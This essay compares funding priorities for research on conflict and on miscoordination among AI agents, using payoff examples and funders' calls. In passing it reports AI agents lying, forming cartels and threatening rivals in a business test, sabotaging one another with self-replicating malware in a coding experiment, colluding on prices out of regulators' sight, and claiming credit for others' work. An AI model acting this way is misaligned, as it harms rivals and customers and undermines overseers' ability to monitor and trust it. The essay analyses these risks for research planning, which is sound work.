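Some coordination failures between agents may persist despite market pressure and experience, but a charity with a limited budget might still prevent more harm by funding other work. The Cooperative AI Foundation has largely taken this view of miscoordination, and gives priority to research on conflict, where the agents' goals partly clash.

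### The case for putting conflict first

The argument for ranking coordination lower starts from neglectedness, which is how little work a problem would receive without a given funder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coordination project and a conflict project would each prevent $10 million of harm. If companies are 90% likely to do the coordination work soon anyway, a grant for it prevents only $1 million of harm on average. If they are 50% likely to do the conflict work, a grant for that prevents $5 million.

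The Cooperative AI Foundation's course teaches that commercial incentives are more likely to drive work on common-interest settings, which it calls "fully cooperative". According to the Foundation's *Assessment Criteria*, its grant reviewers also consider how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon without the grant, and proposals with significant commercial value tend to score worse. In one set of guidelines, the Foundation says it is "very unlikely" to fund projects that it expects private companies to develop.

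The Cooperative AI Foundation also has a reason that doesn't depend on markets. In its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, it says it believes the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives. Reviewers are therefore "significantly less likely" to give work on fully cooperative settings a high score for impact, though the Foundation doesn't ban such work. It had the same policy a year earlier, when it named coordination between driverless cars as an example of a narrow application. It plans to refresh its research priorities in 2027.

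The argument combines four claims:

- Developers will pay for most of the useful work on miscoordination.
- Developers will pay for less of the useful work on conflict.
- Conflict will do more harm, especially as agents become more capable.
- Reviewers can tell which of the two a project is about.

The evidence on incentives, tracing and rare events supports the claim about miscoordination mainly for frequent failures that one company can see and repair. The other claims also have problems.

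### A $10 million call for what markets leave out

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA offered up to $10 million for research on large groups of agents run by different organisations. Google's charitable arm supported the offer. In the Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), the funders expect market forces to deal with some of the problems and others to "fall through the gaps". Each project can receive up to $1 million, so the fund would cover about ten projects of the largest size.

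The selection criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* require applicants to show "philanthropic fit", which means that some failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem their project addresses.

Schmidt Sciences' funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, does not rank conflict above coordination. Its research agenda includes tools to reduce miscoordination, circuit breakers, limits on how fast agents act, and ways to trace failures to particular agents. It excludes work that mainly makes agents more capable, including work on their general ability to cooperate, unless that work has a clear safety purpose. It also excludes methods for making individual agents more cooperative that are tested only on single agents or pairs. A project that taught two models to describe a maze to each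 other more clearly would probably not be funded. A simulated market that showed how agents from many companies behave in a shortage could qualify.

It is hard to tell from the call what companies will pay for by themselves. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) explains that no single lab can solve the problem alone. A sceptic can point out that DeepMind, a leading developer, is helping to pay for shared work, but it is doing so through a fund, for work that its partners think markets would not do. The funders' announcements give only the total, so DeepMind's share could be large or small.

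### Companies lose from disputes too

Failed deals cost companies money, so commerce should reduce some conflict as well. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $120 for a pump that a supplier can make for $100. A sale then creates $20 for them to share. Each company chooses a moderate agent or a tough one. Two moderate agents always agree and split the $20 equally, while a tough agent gets $14 from a moderate one. Two tough agents fail to agree 30% of the time and split the gain equally otherwise, so each company earns $7 on average. The table lists the buyer's gain first:

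| | Supplier's agent is moderate | Supplier's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent is moderate** | $10, $10 | $6, $14 |
| **Buyer's agent is tough** | $14, $6 | $7, $7 |

Each company earns more with a tough agent whatever the other does, so both choose tough agents and earn $7 instead of $10. But if two tough agents failed to agree more than 40% of the time, each company would earn less than $6, and either could earn more by switching to a moderate agent. In this example, commercial pressure keeps the failure rate from staying above 40% but doesn't eliminate failures.

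The Foundation's course points out that companies have clear financial incentives to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit, as well as friendly. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete in business. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the training against hostile agents and to other training for business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

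Both sides can cite this case. Training with an obvious commercial purpose made the agents more aggressive, and Anthropic then corrected the problem without a grant. However, it was correcting its own model in a test. Two companies with aggressive agents would each want the other to tone its agents down first.

Customers have the least influence over the most severe conflicts. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents controlled eight simulated nations. All five language models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. A country can't correct a rival army's agents by switching suppliers. Governments do pay for military research, but they may spend the money on winning wars rather than preventing them. So developers will probably pay for a smaller share of the useful research on conflict than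 on coordination, but the gap is much larger for wars than for failed pump sales.

### When both sides want a deal, but different deals

Reviewers can rank coordination below conflict only if they can tell the two apart. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, describes a "mixed-motive coordination problem", in which agents have to settle on one of several good outcomes but prefer different ones. His example is a pair of people who would rather go to any concert together than go alone. One prefers Stravinsky and the other prefers Bach. Call them Sam and Bea, and suppose they score the evening like this, with Sam's score first:

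| | Bea goes to Bach | Bea goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam goes to Bach** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Sam goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |

Suppose Sam always picks the outcome with the highest total payoff, and Bea always picks the most equal one. Sam goes to Stravinsky, Bea goes to Bach, and both spend the evening alone. Each rule is reasonable, and greater intelligence wouldn't make the two rules match. Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might still have gone to war over Cuba. Sam and Bea could try to agree on a rule first, but each rule favours one of them, so they would have the same problem again.

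Hospitals' agents could fail in the same way. Suppose a supplier has 300 boxes of masks left. Hospital A normally orders 400 and hospital B normally orders 200. A's agent divides shortages in proportion to normal orders, so it asks for 200 boxes. B's agent divides them equally, so it asks for 150. Together they ask for 50 more boxes than the supplier has. If they can't agree by evening, the supplier sells everything to someone else, and each hospital loses at least 100 boxes because of a disagreement over 50.

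Under Hammond and colleagues' definitions this is conflict, because each hospital prefers a different outcome. But a shared rule would solve it, much as a rule settles which side of the road to drive on. If B's agent can predict that A's will insist on 200 boxes, it does better to take 100 than to get nothing.

The Foundation's lower impact score applies only to projects on fully cooperative settings, so a project on dividing shortages should not receive it. Fully cooperative settings mostly arise inside one company, where the argument for leaving the work to the market is strongest. When the agents belong to different companies, whether a project counts as coordination or conflict may depend on how the applicant describes it.

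Torges also gives a reason to work on shared rules early, before developers know which side of a bargain their agents will be on. Suppose a developer expects its agents to buy for the large hospital half the time and for the small one half the time. The proportional rule gives them 200 boxes when they buy for the large hospital and 100 when they buy for the small one, an average of 150, and the equal rule always gives them 150. The developer has no reason to insist on either rule, so it can easily agree with its rivals. Once it knows that most of its customers are large hospitals, it has a reason to insist on the proportional rule.

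Trial and error could also produce compatible rules, but Torges thinks this would need repeated encounters and good feedback. He suggests that agents from different labs could meet in shared training environments or tournaments, which would supply some of that feedback before release. He also suggests requiring every new system to pass tests against existing ones, but warns that developers might then race to release first, because later systems would have to adapt to earlier ones.

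### Does greater ability widen the gap?

Hammond and colleagues think it possible that more capable AI agents will have fewer coordination failures but worse conflicts. If so, conflict will account for a growing share of the harm, and research on it should stay useful for longer than research on coordination.

The experiments Hammond and colleagues describe don't test this directly. In one, 15 language models managed shared resources, such as a lake that several agents fished. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Greater ability hadn't solved the problem, but Hammond and colleagues present 54% as the best the models could manage, so the result isn't evidence that more capable models did worse. They also note that AI could reduce conflict by finding compromises people miss or monitoring whether both sides keep an agreement.

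Another experiment suggests that miscoordination between capable agents can lead to conflict. Anthropic had several Claude agents work on the same code with slightly different goals, such as converting it into different programming languages. Anderson reports that the agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with "self-replicating malware". In an ordinary company, instructions like these would probably be a manager's mistake, and one question would clear it up. Research on how an agent should react when another agent keeps undoing its work would reduce both miscoordination and conflict, so it is hard to assign to either budget.

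### Better teamwork can also help a cartel

Coordination research can also do harm. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to take direction from another agent played an important role in the July attack on Hugging Face, because it taught them to defer to other agents. He warns that agents that readily drop their own task for a group's make large-scale collusion more likely. This training also rewards short messages, which people may find harder to monitor.

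Even the harmless-looking skill of picking the option that stands out can lead to collusion. Sellers' pricing agents might use it, as agents did in the lever game, and settle on the same high price, such as $99, without exchanging a message that a regulator could find.

This is a reason for care, but not for preferring research on conflict. The members of a cartel have to agree on a price, which is mostly a coordination problem. They also have to resist undercutting one another, and each seller faces the same temptation as the companies choosing tough agents. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents could avoid conflict by making credible commitments, which are promises that others can rely on. Such promises would also help a cartel hold its price.

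Anderson finds risks in every kind of training he considers. Training agents to cooperate may encourage collusion, and training them to compete may encourage conflict. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a shared task may lead agents to claim credit for work they didn't do. A funder can still choose safer projects, such as public rules, shared records and joint tests, which make agents' dealings easier for outsiders to check. A general ability to guess a partner's intentions, by contrast, is as useful for collusion as for legitimate cooperation. This may be why the June call excludes general cooperative abilities.

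### Well funded on average, neglected in one part

Companies may spend heavily on coordination and still leave one part of it almost untouched. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a problem prevents the same amount of harm, and call that amount the problem's importance. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to the importance divided by what others already spend. All the figures in this table are invented:

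| | Importance | Others' spending per year | Value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 100 | $5 million | 20 |
| Coordination as a whole | 100 | $100 million | 1 |
| Everyday coordination only | 90 | $99.5 million | 0.9 |
| Joint failures in crises only | 10 | $0.5 million | 20 |

The first extra dollars spent on research into joint failures in crises do as much good as those spent on conflict research. A funder who looks only at coordination as a whole will miss this, find conflict research 20 times better, and reject every coordination proposal. The value of an extra dollar halves after another $0.5 million for joint failures in crises, but only after another $5 million for conflict. A funder with $10 million would do the most good by giving about $9.1 million to conflict, $0.9 million to joint failures in crises, and nothing to everyday coordination.

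The funding split depends heavily on how important crises are. If their importance were 1 instead of 10, and the importance of conflict stayed the same, the funder should spend nothing on crisis research. Nobody can measure the importance of crises yet, because the worst failures may come without warning before the first disaster.

The ranking also depends on how likely the research is to succeed. Torges expects agreements on compatibility to largely enforce themselves. Methods for reducing conflict are less advanced. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that researchers had tried many of them only on relatively simple agents, not on language-model agents. If work on joint failures were twice as likely to succeed as the example assumes, its best share of the $10 million would rise to about $2.1 million.

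Some conflict research is well funded too. Companies already have a reason to pay for agents that lose fewer business deals, so a funder should ask the same questions about a negotiation project as about a coordination project.

Several research questions about coordination probably belong in the neglected part:

| Research question | Why a company may not pay | Does the June 2026 call cover it? |
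|---|---|---|
| How do many companies' agents behave together in a shortage or blackout? | It would need access to its rivals' agents | Yes |
| Which simulated failures also happen in real use? | Its rivals would benefit from the answer for free | Yes |
| How can investigators trace a joint failure when each company holds part of the record? | It might turn out to be at fault | Yes |
| When should many agents stop, and how should they restart? | It loses business if it stops alone | Yes, for stopping and slowing agents |
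| What counts as a near miss between two agents? | Its own records may show a normal sale | Partly, through work on tracking incidents |
| Which rule should agents use to divide scarce goods? | It prefers the rule that favours its customers | Only the technical side |

Better tests would help with most of these, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has funded work on testing before. Its *Research Grants 2025* gave especially high priority to understanding and evaluating the abilities and tendencies that affect cooperation.

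Reviewers could sort proposals by asking whether one company could do the work with its own agents and keep most of the benefit. For example, a developer can teach its purchasing agent to ask what "partially confirmed" means, and its customers will notice fewer duplicate orders, so it doesn't need a charity's money. But it can't find out on its own how 20 companies' agents would react if half the country's supply of a drug disappeared overnight.
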